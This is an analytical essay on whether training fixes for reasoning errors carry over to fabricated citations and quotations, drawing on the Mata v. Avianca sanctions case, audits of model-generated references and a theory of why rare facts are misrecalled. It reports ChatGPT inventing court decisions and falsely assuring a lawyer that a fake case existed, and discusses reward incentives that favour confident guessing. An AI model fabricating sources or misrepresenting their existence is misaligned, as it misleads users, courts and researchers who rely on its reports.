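# Why fixes for reasoning errors may not transfer to fabricated quotes and references

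## Kinds of false statement and what it means for a fix to transfer

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text, and some of it is false. People usually call these falsehoods hallucinations. The term covers arithmetic errors, wrong dates, made-up books and made-up quotes, so people can easily mistake a fix for one kind for a fix for all of them.

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (31 May 2023) reported that feedback on each step of a solution gave better results on mathematics problems than feedback on the final answer alone. The errors OpenAI wanted to remove were "logical mistakes, often called hallucinations". All the results came from mathematics, and OpenAI said it was unknown how broadly they would generalise beyond it.

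Six days earlier a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had admitted that court decisions he had relied on came from ChatGPT and did not exist. His client, Roberto Mata, was suing the airline Avianca over a knee injury. Avianca argued that the claim came too late, so Schwartz looked for precedents in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023) reviewed the chat history in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*. Schwartz had typed requests such as "show me more cases", and the chatbot "complied by making them up". When he asked whether one of the cases, Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, was real, ChatGPT answered that it was and that the standard legal databases had it.

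The International Business Times combined the two stories in *OpenAI Announces New Approach To Fight AI 'Hallucinations' After Legal Fabrications*, but OpenAI's announcement does not mention the lawsuit. Karl Cobbe, one of the researchers, told CNBC that OpenAI had not invented process supervision and was only helping to push it forward.

The outside experts CNBC asked were doubtful. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University pointed out that people worried about models making up citations. "There is no evidence in this paper that this would work for that," he said, though he added that he was not predicting failure (Inquirer Technology, *ChatGPT Hallucinations Could Be Eliminated With New OpenAI Solution*, 2023). An experiment could settle his doubt. Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, doubted that the method alone would do much about wrong results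 in everyday use, and asked whether OpenAI would put it into its products. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, advised people to read the work as corporate research, since OpenAI had not disclosed basic details of the data behind its GPT-4 model.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind the announcement, can make it easy to confuse invented facts with reasoning errors. It begins with the tendency of models to "invent facts in moments of uncertainty", and the next sentence is about a single logical error that derails a long solution. Inventing a fact and making a faulty inference may not be the same failure.

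### How a model writes, and what a reward does

A language model takes a piece of text and computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. The program picks a token, often at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer made of tokens t₁ to tₙ is therefore a product:

P(answer | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | prompt, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

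The model does not use a catalogue or a calculator in this loop unless developers attach such tools. Without them, it produces a sum, a birthday and a page number by the same procedure.

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers that pretraining first sets to useful values. During pretraining, the computer goes through an enormous collection of text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. This makes some facts in the collection recoverable, but not others.

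Developers may then continue the same next-token training on a smaller set of good answers, which is called fine-tuning. Or they may use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more probable. The score is called the reward. Any writing habit that raises the reward will tend to become more common, including habits the designers of the score never considered. Where no simple rule can compute the score, developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict it.

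Suppose a user asks what 17 tickets at 24 euros cost. The model correctly works out 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, but adds them to get 398 instead of 408. An outcome reward depends only on the final figure, so this solution gets no reward. With a process reward, both multiplications are marked correct and the addition is marked wrong. If the model had made two mistakes that cancelled out, it would have received the full outcome reward.

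Lightman and colleagues hired people to label steps in this way, as positive, negative or neutral. They used the labels to train a reward model, which picked the best of many solutions written by a separate model. They did not train that separate model with reinforcement learning, so the 2023 experiment could not have shown how step rewards change what a model writes, in mathematics or in a legal brief.

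### Six kinds of error

The ticket sum is a **logical slip**, a wrong inference or calculation from correct premises. A reader can catch it by hand or with a calculator, using only what is on the page.

Suppose the user asks when a minor nineteenth-century botanist was born. The model answers 3 March 1821, but the parish register gives 19 August 1824. If the model has not stored the date, or cannot recall it, this is a **knowledge gap**. Rereading the answer doesn't help, because the answer contains no faulty step. The checker needs an outside record or, failing that, some sign that the date was a guess.

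A wrong date does not by itself prove a gap in the model's knowledge, though. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose repeating the question with different wordings, instructions and token-sampling settings, without adding hints. If any attempt gets the right answer, they class the error as a semantic illusion. The term comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People answer "two" even though they know the ark was Noah's. If every attempt gets a confident wrong answer, the error is a confabulation. If no attempt gets the right answer but at least one gets an admission of uncertainty, they do not count the error as a hallucination. These labels depend on how many variations the tester tries. Another rewording can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the count of confabulations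 is an upper limit on the number of errors for which the model cannot produce the right answer.

Next the user wants a paper on step rewards and memory, and the model offers Harlan and Osei, "Stepwise Rewards and Truthful Recall", *Journal of Machine Cognition*, 2019. The authors, article and journal are all made up. This is a **fabricated reference**, a citation to a work, case or page that does not exist. You can check for one by searching catalogues, but a failed search proves little on its own. When Schwartz could not find Varghese, he told himself, "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed." *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an examination of references in computing-education research, therefore requires both that repeated manual searches fail and that the reference contain verifiably false details. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimates 146,932 non-existent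 citations in research papers for 2025, and Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports 2,334 court cases with hallucinated material.

A **corrupted reference** points to a real work but has the wrong authors, title, year, venue or identifier. For example, a model might cite *Let's Verify Step by Step* as a 2021 article by Lightman and Osei in *Nature*. To catch this, someone has to find the true record and compare the two field by field.

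Researchers disagree about where corruption ends and fabrication begins. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for checking references, counts a citation as hallucinated if no authoritative source matches all of its essential fields. Read literally, this rule includes a citation with one wrong year. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, would not count a slightly wrong year, which often comes from a database error. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) describes studies that compare from three to more than seven fields, some with yes-or-no judgments and some with weighted scores. Two published rates of "hallucinated references" may therefore measure different things.

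Suppose instead that the model gets every detail of *Let's Verify Step by Step* right, but cites it for the claim that step rewards stop models from inventing references. The paper contains no such finding, so this is an **unsupported citation**. It passes every catalogue check. As Tay points out, a database match can show that a paper is real, but not that it supports the sentence that cites it. Someone has to read the source to judge that, and competent readers may disagree. Confusingly, the medical reviews that *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) builds on call this a quotation error, even when there are no quotation marks.

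A **fabricated quote** attributes words to someone who never wrote or said them. For example, a model might claim that Lightman and colleagues wrote "step rewards abolish invention in every field", which they did not. With the full text, this is among the easiest errors to catch, since a computer can search for the string. Without it, as with a paywalled book or an unrecorded speech, catching the error may be close to impossible.

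Real output mixes these freely. Castel found most of the list inside the single fake opinion in Varghese:

- It cites Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp., which does not exist. A different case begins on the page given.
- It cites Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines as a 2008 appeals court decision. The real case of that name is a Supreme Court decision of 1996.
- It cites Begier v. I.R.S., a real case with a correct citation, on the bankruptcy stay, which that case does not discuss.
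- It quotes language on the purpose of the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs such claims, from a real Supreme Court decision that does not contain it.

The reasoning was bad too. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish". In it, the plaintiff files for one type of bankruptcy and later, without explanation, is in another. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of such rulings, lists the whole affair as ten fabricated cases, one false quote and seven misrepresented cases.

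A grader that checked the opinion step by step might well have flagged the muddled account of the bankruptcies. It could not have flagged the citation to Holliday without access to a law library, because the name, volume and page number all look right and the only error is that the case does not exist.

### What would count as transfer

When someone claims that a fix for reasoning errors also works on invented references, the claim can have two quite different meanings.

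**Transfer of training** means that training against one kind of error also reduces another kind, without new labels or tools for it. For example, developers would reward a model for sound steps in algebra, and it would then invent fewer court cases, even though they had never shown it examples of real or fake ones. **Reuse of a method** means applying the same technique to another kind of error with new labels. For example, developers would take the technique of grading each step, hire lawyers to mark every citation in thousands of briefs as real or not, and train a new grader on those marks. If that works, the technique is general, but the developers still have to pay for new labels.

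The difference matters in practice because mathematical answers are quick to check. If training transfers, exercises with known answers could make a model more reliable in law or history, where checking is slow. If only the method transfers, each kind of error needs its own data or checker.

There is a reasonable case for expecting some transfer of training. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) attributes confident untrue answers to one broad cause, which is that standard training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If guessing is a single habit, weakening it in one place might weaken it elsewhere. But a model cannot use reasoning to recover a volume number it never stored. At most, a better habit could lead it to say that it does not have the number. That would still help a judge a great deal, but it would not make the reference correct.

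The same account of guessing suggests a third possibility, that a fix for one kind of error makes another kind worse. The paper that Futurism quoted in *Lies Generator* states that "guessing when uncertain improves test performance". On a test that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while a blank earns nothing. Rewarding correct final answers in mathematics creates the same incentive. It could improve a model's mathematics while making the model more likely to answer when uncertain, which in a bibliography means inventing references. This argument is based on incentives, not on a measurement of the effect.

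A fix can also replace one kind of error with another. A model that looks up real papers might stop citing imaginary ones and start citing real ones for claims they do not contain. A single overall hallucination rate would not show this change.

Only one experimental design directly tests whether training transfers. Researchers train a model against one kind of error, give it no labels or tools for a second kind, and count errors of the second kind before and after training. Preferably, they also compare the model with a copy that had the same amount of training on something unrelated. Experiments with step rewards, calibration (how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right) and abstention (declining to answer or admitting ignorance) can all use this design, but they provide evidence about fabricated references only if researchers count those references.

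Other evidence is less direct. Audits of published papers and model output show how common each kind of error is and whether it is becoming rarer, but so much changes between one model and the next that audits can seldom show which remedy caused an improvement. Theory can give reasons why a rarely mentioned record should be harder to recall than a rule of arithmetic, and so predict where training should not transfer. Experiments that separate missing knowledge from misused knowledge can show which errors a model could correct using what it already knows. Tests of retrieval, where a system looks up documents and gives their text to the model, measure the effect of a new tool, so success there is not evidence that training transfers, though these tests are useful for seeing whether one error replaces another. Studies of quotation can compare a model working from memory with the same model working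 from a supplied text, and so separate failing to recall the words from failing to copy them.

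## Audits of references written by models and found in publications

People began counting invented references within months of ChatGPT's release. In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's did not exist. Naser (2026) reports in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* that many of the fakes put real researchers' names on made-up titles.

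This drop may reflect general progress carrying over to references, since GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at nearly everything. If so, references should have kept improving in later models. Two large audits from 2026, one of them Naser's, can show whether they did, though the audits are natural experiments at best because so much differs between one model and the next.

### Two model families that moved in opposite directions

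Naser asked ten small and mid-sized models for references on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and artificial intelligence. Some prompts asked for the most influential papers on a topic and others for the most significant advances since 2020. Naser ran each prompt three times. A program then searched three online catalogues for each of the 69,557 citations the models returned. By Naser's main measure, the share of citations without a good match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

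The table compares an older and a newer generation of model in each of two pairs. The last column uses a looser matching threshold, which affects the results considerably.

| Model | Citations given | Unmatched, main threshold | Unmatched, looser threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5-mini (successor) | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
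| Claude Haiku 4.5 (successor) | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

Haiku 4.5 is the more capable of the two Anthropic models, but it did worse. So greater general capability does not reliably lead to better references. Naser suggests several possible reasons, including that the training data was narrower or that Anthropic never tested citations during development, but cannot tell which are correct.

The OpenAI pair appears to show the opposite pattern, but GPT-5-mini also gave fewer than half as many citations as the other model, which complicates the comparison more than Naser acknowledges.

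The appendix to Naser's paper describes a condition in which the model had to pick five papers from a list it was given. This tests very little about memory, yet the overall rates seem to include these picks. The unmatched rate was 74.1% for prompts for recent work and 55.0% for prompts for influential work, but only 41.7% over all 69,557 citations. The total must therefore include another large group of citations with a much lower rate, most likely the picks from lists.

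The response counts fit this explanation. Each model gave 1,515 responses, of which 303 were in a control condition, 606 answered requests for papers from memory (101 topics, two wordings, three repeats), and 606 answered requests to pick papers from a list. The instructions asked for at least eight papers from memory and exactly five from a list, so a model that followed them would give about 606 × 8 + 606 × 5 = 7,878 citations. GPT-4o-mini gave 7,824. GPT-5-mini gave 3,555, and if it picked five papers from every list, only about 525 of those came from memory, less than one per request.

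In that case the 11.4% mostly measures how well GPT-5-mini copies from a list. It may still reflect a real improvement, but largely in avoiding citing from memory, and the published totals don't show how often its few references from memory were wrong. The 74.1% and 55.0% are a better guide to what models do from memory, although they are based on the same strict threshold. All ten models did worse on recent work, probably because they recall famous papers more easily.

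Naser also concludes that prompts induce hallucinated citations and that models have no intrinsic tendency to produce them. The evidence is that the models gave no citations in 3,030 control responses. But the control prompt told them not to cite specific papers, authors or references, so the absence of citations shows only that they followed the instruction.

### What Naser's matching score counts

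Naser's program scores each citation against the closest record it can find:

score = 60 × title similarity + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement

Title similarity is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. A score of 80 or more counts as a confirmed match. In the headline rates, any score below 80 counts as hallucinated.

That rule is harsh. If a model gives the right authors and year but drops the subtitle, leaving six of the title's ten words, the citation scores 36 + 20 + 20 = 76 and counts as hallucinated, although a reader could still find the paper from it.

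Of the citations Naser counts as hallucinated, 58.3% score between 65 and 79. Naser had another model, GPT-4.1-mini with web search, check 75 of these, and it classified 71 as real. If the sample is typical, more than half of the "hallucinated" citations point to real papers. Lowering the threshold to 65 cuts the overall rate from 41.7% to about 17% and narrows the range across models to between 9.3% and 23.8%. GPT-4.1-mini could have made mistakes too, but it would have had to be wrong about most of the sample for the headline rates to hold.

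Under the looser threshold, GPT-5-mini still does better than GPT-4o-mini, and the newer Haiku still does worse than the older one, but both differences are smaller. The GPT gain shrinks from 33.9 points to 7.4, and the Haiku loss from 8.0 points to 3.6.

Naser's claim that models mostly distort real references and seldom invent them is less well supported. It rests on the finding that only 6.0% of the hallucinated citations resemble nothing in the catalogues. But most of the supposed distortions score 65–79, and most citations in that band are usable references. About three quarters of the citations below that band score 50–64. Naser calls these corrupted versions of real titles, but an invented title can also score in this range. The right author and year earn 40 points, so a made-up title needs a similarity of only one sixth to some real paper by that author from that year to reach 50.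 Walters and Wilder described similar fakes in 2023.

The audit does not settle whether corrupted or fabricated references are more common. The answer matters for whether fixes for reasoning errors transfer, because a model that corrupts a reference has stored part of the record and might recover more of it with care, while a model that fabricates one may have nothing to recover.

### Step-by-step reasoning, search and shorter lists

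The other large audit, *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), directly tested some possible remedies. It requested a total of 375,440 references from 13 models in 40 areas of computer science. Of the 331,809 returned in a usable format, 50.3% failed its check.

Their check is simpler than Naser's and more trustworthy. It compares only titles, and passes a reference if its title is at least 90% similar, character by character, to a real one. The researchers looked up 400 passed and 400 failed references by hand, and found that all 400 passes and 392 of the 400 failures were correct. The method misses corrupted references whose titles are right.

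In half of the runs, they also switched on both online search and chain-of-thought prompting, an instruction to write out the reasoning before answering. They varied the number of references requested at a time (10, 20 or 30). The table gives the percentage of references that failed.

| Model | All runs | Search and reasoning off | Both on | 10 refs | 20 refs | 30 refs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
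| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 14.2 | 14.7 | 13.8 | 15.3 | 13.3 | 12.4 |
| GLM-4.5 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 21.3 | 20.9 | 21.8 | 21.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.8 | 21.4 | 22.3 | 23.0 | 20.1 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 23.5 | 23.8 | 23.2 | 24.4 | 23.0 | 21.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 41.9 | 42.3 | 41.5 | 42.2 | 41.8 | 40.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.8 | 44.2 | 47.5 | 45.8 | 44.8 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 42.5 | 59.0 | 44.1 | 60.0 | 57.2 |
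| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.5 | 59.7 | 59.3 | 59.7 | 59.1 | 59.2 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 71.9 | 75.8 | 68.1 | 75.5 | 65.6 | 70.7 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 78.6 | 75.8 | 94.5 | 79.0 | 77.3 | 84.3 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80.0 | 80.3 | 79.7 | 79.8 | 81.2 | 78.6 |
| Phi-4 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 86.3 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 94.9 | 95.3 | 94.6 | 94.6 | 94.6 | 97.1 |

The order of the models is informative in itself. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the best reasoners of 2025, and both did far worse here than DeepSeek-V3.1. (The bottom of the table is less telling, since several of those models are small, and UI-TARS is built to operate computer screens.)

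Switching on search and reasoning made no consistent difference. Nine of the 13 models changed by less than one percentage point, while GPT-5 got worse by 16 points and ERNIE improved by almost 8. The length of the list mattered little on average, though GPT-5 did much better when it was asked for only 10 references. Xu and colleagues take these results as a sign that the models are limited by their knowledge of the literature, whatever the prompt.

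These runs don't support so strong a conclusion, because search and reasoning were turned on and off together, so a benefit from one could hide harm from the other. The researchers also reached the models through an intermediary service, and they warn that its settings may not turn on a developer's own search and reasoning tools. The tiny changes make this more plausible, because actually searching the web should change a model's rate by more than a point. Search can make a difference even if it doesn't prevent every fabrication. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that systems with search still fabricated 3–13% of the web addresses they cited.

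The prompt is also a problem because it required an exact number of references and ruled out apologies and empty lists, so a model that knew four suitable papers had to produce six more. The resulting rates measure forced guessing and are weak evidence of how a model behaves when it may stop early. GPT-5-mini seems to have got its good score from Naser by stopping early.

Better evidence on reasoning comes from Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*. They gave GPT-5.5 the titles and abstracts of 1,000 published papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each. They ran every request twice without search, changing only the reasoning effort, which was low in one run and high in the other.

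With high effort, the average share of references that matched a catalogue record rose from 78.3% to 84.8%. The share with no acceptable match fell from 12.4% to 6.8%, and the rest were possible matches. The share with correct metadata rose from 61.5% to 71.7%. The share that matched a record rose in every field of research, by 1.8 to 12.0 percentage points.

The model's parameters were the same in both runs, so high effort cannot have added knowledge. The model could therefore have avoided some of the bad references at low effort with what it had already stored. The extra reasoning may have helped the model to recall records or reject doubtful ones, or it may have led it to cite famous papers that catalogues cover well, a possibility Mobini and colleagues raise. They also scored the summaries of the model's reasoning for signs of caution and checking. Those signs were more common at high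 effort, but within either setting, the papers whose summaries showed more of them did not get more verifiable references.

This result shows a benefit from using reasoning, but it isn't evidence that training transfers. It does rule out the strong claim that reasoning cannot improve references that models write from memory.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether models can check references, which is a different task from writing them. They showed each of their 13 models 100 entries from published papers, half valid and half invalid, and asked which were accurate. Average accuracy was 38%, with GPT-5 at 36% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 27%. Random guessing would give about 50%, so something about the entries probably misled the models in the same direction. I would not read this as a general measure of how well models can check references.

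In both audits, models tended to repeat real references when asked the same question again but mostly changed invented ones, so inconsistency is some indication that a model is guessing. In Naser's data, 88.9% of citations that appeared in at least two of three repeats had a match, compared with 28.6% of those that appeared once. Picks from the supplied lists may inflate that difference, but Xu and colleagues used no such lists and found the same pattern. For DeepSeek, the overlap between runs averaged 0.58 for valid references and 0.23 for invalid ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

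### Newer models and the errors that remain

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, tested models released between March 2023 and May 2026. They took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it without web search. In 50 of the passages, the removed reference was a known fake, so there may have been no obvious right answer.

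Of all 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that does not seem to exist. The rate was 35.3% for the five models first released in 2026, which suggests progress, though newer models also have more recent training data.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest overall rate of fabrication, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time, saying that it could not supply reliable bibliographic information. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always answered and fabricated 13.0%. Opus 4.8's low rate therefore came from declining to answer, and it did not decline selectively enough to make its remaining answers especially reliable.

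References to real papers also contained errors. Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave a real paper with a working identifier about equally often, in 76.6% and 77.6% of responses. But Opus 4.6 got the authors right in 78.7% of those references, compared with 68.4% for GPT-5.5 and only 28.7% for Sonnet 4.5. When the authors were wrong, usually the first was correct and the model had made up the rest. Journal and year were right more than 95% of the time across all models. Finding a real paper and describing it correctly are evidently separate abilities, so a remedy could improve one without the other.

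Fabrication rates varied widely among models trained for reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 fabricated 33.6% of its references. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which were also trained with reinforcement learning to reason step by step, fabricated 78.6% and 89.2% of theirs. If this kind of training carried over strongly to references, the gpt-oss models should have done much better. Both are much smaller than DeepSeek-R1, and for every developer whose models Topaz and colleagues could compare by size, the smallest model produced the fewest verifiable references. How much a model can store seems to matter more here than whether it has learned to reason, though these models also differ in other ways.

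Legal citations can show a very different mix of errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and examined 5,140 citations of numbered legal provisions. Only 1.6% of the provisions did not exist, but 45.2% were real provisions that did not support the claim. A likely reason is that most short numbers belong to some law, so a wrong guess tends to match a real one, while a wrong guess at a paper title matches no real paper. The same habit of guessing could therefore produce fabricated references in one field and unsupported citations in another. An audit that checked only whether the provisions exist would have found errors in just 1.6% of the Colombian citations.

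The newest models in these tests are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which the researchers queried between April and September 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since.

### Invented references in published papers

When an author uses a model's reference in a paper, someone may check it first. Audits of publications therefore measure models and people together.

Yin's estimate of 146,932 non-existent citations in 2025, mentioned earlier, comes from an examination of 111 million references in the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and the medical archive PubMed Central. A program looks for each title in large databases and then in Google Scholar. Some genuine references can't be found because they are obscure or badly formatted. The share of references that couldn't be found was fairly stable until late 2022, so Yin treats it as a baseline and attributes the excess since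 then to language models. This gives an estimate of how many references are fake but doesn't identify which ones.

By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. The data end in that month, and the annual total assumes the trend continued to December.

The estimate is weakest in its baseline, because the excess would grow even if no references were fabricated, had authors started to cite more obscure material after 2022 for some other reason. That explanation is less likely because Yin removes references to non-academic sources before counting, and because the excess is larger where AI-assisted writing seems more common, both across fields on arXiv (a correlation of 0.44) and across individual papers. I find the attribution to language models convincing, although the exact total could be quite inaccurate. The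 estimate also leaves out unsupported citations and references with a real title but wrong authors.

Most affected papers contain only a few unmatched references among many good ones, as you would expect if authors accept a model's suggestions without checking each one. Later checks miss most non-existent references. Yin estimates that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. When bioRxiv preprints were later published in journals, 85.3% of their non-existent references were still there.

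Xu and colleagues used their program to check 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers from eight leading conferences on artificial intelligence and computer security between 2020 and 2025. Sixteen research assistants then spent about a month looking up the 2,530 citations it flagged. More than half, 1,301, were valid, and another 490 pointed to websites and other non-academic sources. The remaining 739 were invalid, of which 603 were untraceable and 136 had wrong details. These invalid citations appeared in 604 papers, or 1.07% of those checked.

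The yearly share of affected papers stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% from 2020 to 2024, then rose to 1.61% in 2025. Some papers were affected before ChatGPT was released, so people also produce bad references without language models. For instance, sixteen papers cite the computer-vision method AugMix under the same wrong title, probably because the "cite" button on the reviewing website OpenReview supplies that title.

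According to *Hallucination Detector* (2026), an earlier audit by Topaz and colleagues found that about one in 2,828 biomedical papers contained a fabricated reference in 2023, and one in 277 in early 2026.

These studies all find that the problem is growing, but their estimates of its size differ. One in 277 papers is 0.36%, whereas Yin finds that the share of papers with at least one invented reference rose by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the collection, so even the low end is several times higher. Part of the gap may arise because Yin's statistical excess includes fakes that no one could confirm individually, while the other two teams count only references they have flagged and will miss some. Automatic checks also flag some real references as fake. *HALLMARK* (2026) notes that the conference ICLR, which screened its 2026 submissions for invented references, reported a significant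 rate of false alarms.

### Invented cases in court filings

Charlotin's database held about 712 court decisions on hallucinated material at the end of 2025, around 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Vaquill (2026) found 2,184 on 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were from the United States. Robert reported a total of 2,334 in November, so the list had more than tripled in eleven months.

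Each entry is a decision in which a judge addressed the matter, so the list omits every fake that nobody noticed. It also grows when judges and opposing lawyers become more suspicious. Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. They often lack the means to check a citation. Lee's (2026) separate British list, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reached 100 in October, but it combines suspected and confirmed cases. Some decisions also concern invented quotations, so the totals do not measure fabricated references alone.

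### Why more use can hide better models

It would be easy to argue from these trends that nothing transfers. Reasoning models became common in 2025, and invented references kept increasing in papers and in court. Yin remarks on this coincidence too. But the number that reaches print depends on much more than the model:

invented references in print = references written × share taken from a model × share of those that are invented × share that nobody catches

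If authors take 10% of their references from a model and the model invents 20% of those, then 2% of all references are fake before anyone checks. If a later model invents only 10%, but authors take 40% of their references from it, the share of fakes doubles to 4%.

AI use has grown a lot. Topaz and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing. Hicks reports a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Neither figure measures how many references came from a model, which is the number needed for the formula.

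The way people use models has also changed. Yin finds the steepest rise from mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT came out, and suggests that newer tools that automatically search for and write citations may explain the delay. Xu and colleagues similarly suggest that programs that draft whole sections of a paper may explain the jump in 2025. Neither study tested these explanations.

In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 41.5% of the 94 researchers admitted to copying reference entries without looking at them, and 76.7% of the 30 reviewers did not check references thoroughly. On arXiv, authors who cited non-existent work had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than comparable authors. If models mainly brought less experienced writers into publishing, the number of fabricated references in print could rise even while each model's error rate fell.

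## Theory of why rare records are recalled wrongly

The audits show that better reasoners do not always write better references, but they cannot explain why. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives part of the reason by proving that a model that imitates its training text well will state falsehoods at a certain rate, even if that text contains no errors. The proof covers only some kinds of fact, so it is relevant to whether one fix can work for all of them.

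### Arbitrary and systematic facts

A systematic fact follows from a rule. Kalai and Vempala's example is the inequality 572 < 120523, which a model can get right without having seen it if it has learned how numbers are ordered. They illustrate arbitrary facts, which no rule implies, with a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. If the post is missing from the training data, a model can't infer what she ate from the rest of the data.

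The theory covers only arbitrary facts. It applies to a model straight after pretraining, writing without a prompt, and makes several assumptions in the model's favour, such as that the world never changes. The result depends mainly on two other assumptions. False statements must far outnumber true ones, which is plausible for lunches, since there are many more meals that Wilkins did not eat than meals Wilkins did. And among the statements missing from the training data, the model must have no way to tell true from false.

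### Estimating what the training data leave out

Suppose a training set contains 10,000 mentions of facts of one type, and 2,000 of those facts are mentioned only once. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 based on an idea from Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next mention from the same source will be of a fact missing from the set. In this case, the estimate is 2,000 ÷ 10,000, or 20%.

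To see why, suppose that one of the 10,000 mentions, picked at random, had arrived last. Its fact would have been new only if it appeared nowhere else in the set, which is true for 2,000 of the 10,000. The next mention to arrive has about the same chance, one in five, of stating a new fact.

The estimate is the number of facts that appear once divided by the total number of mentions, not by the number of distinct facts. If the other 8,000 mentions all repeat the same 500 facts, the set has 2,500 distinct facts, and 2,000 of them (80%) appear once. The estimate is still 2,000 out of 10,000 mentions, or 20%.

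A model that imitates this source well will also generate statements that are not in the training set about 20% of the time. It cannot distinguish true unseen statements from false ones, and most are false, so nearly all of its new statements will be false. About 20% of the statements of this type that it generates should therefore be false.

"Imitates well" here means what Kalai and Vempala call calibration. A model is calibrated if, when all the statements it writes with the same probability are grouped together, the total probability it gives each group equals that group's share of real text. This doesn't require the model to distinguish true statements from false ones within a group. A model that only repeated its training data would never state a falsehood in this idealised world, but it would not be calibrated, because it would give no probability to the unseen statements that make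 up 20% of real text.

Calibration more commonly means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model that answers "I don't know" whenever it hasn't learned a person's birthday may be well calibrated in this sense, but it fails Kalai and Vempala's condition because it writes refusals where real text has birthdays. So the title of their paper does not mean that training a model to report its confidence accurately will make it hallucinate.

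### The lower bound

For the simplest version of the theory, Kalai and Vempala prove that the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

false share ≥ once-only share − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements ÷ possible false statements) − 7/√n

- The **false share** is the proportion of the model's generated facts that are false.
- The **once-only share** is the Good-Turing estimate, 0.20 in the example.
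- **Miscalibration** measures how far the model departs from the calibration condition, from 0 to 1.
- The **ratio of true to false statements** is tiny for many kinds of fact. With a million false statements for each true one, the term is 0.0003.
- The last term allows for chance in a training set of n mentions. For 10,000 mentions it is 0.07.

A perfectly calibrated model in the example must therefore be wrong at least 13% of the time, though its expected error rate is 20%. With a million mentions and the same once-only share, this minimum rises to 19.3%. For the model that only recites, miscalibration of about 0.20 pushes the bound below zero, so it could make no errors without contradicting the theorem.

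This bound cannot be much higher. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple program that recites a training fact 80% of the time and picks an unseen statement at random the other 20%. The program is very nearly calibrated, yet at most 20% of its output is false.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction on very simple models that choose each word based only on the previous one. They trained the models on film records and varied the share of records that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false output rose from about 0% to about 50%. The share of false output could stay below the share of records that appeared once because the models also became less calibrated.

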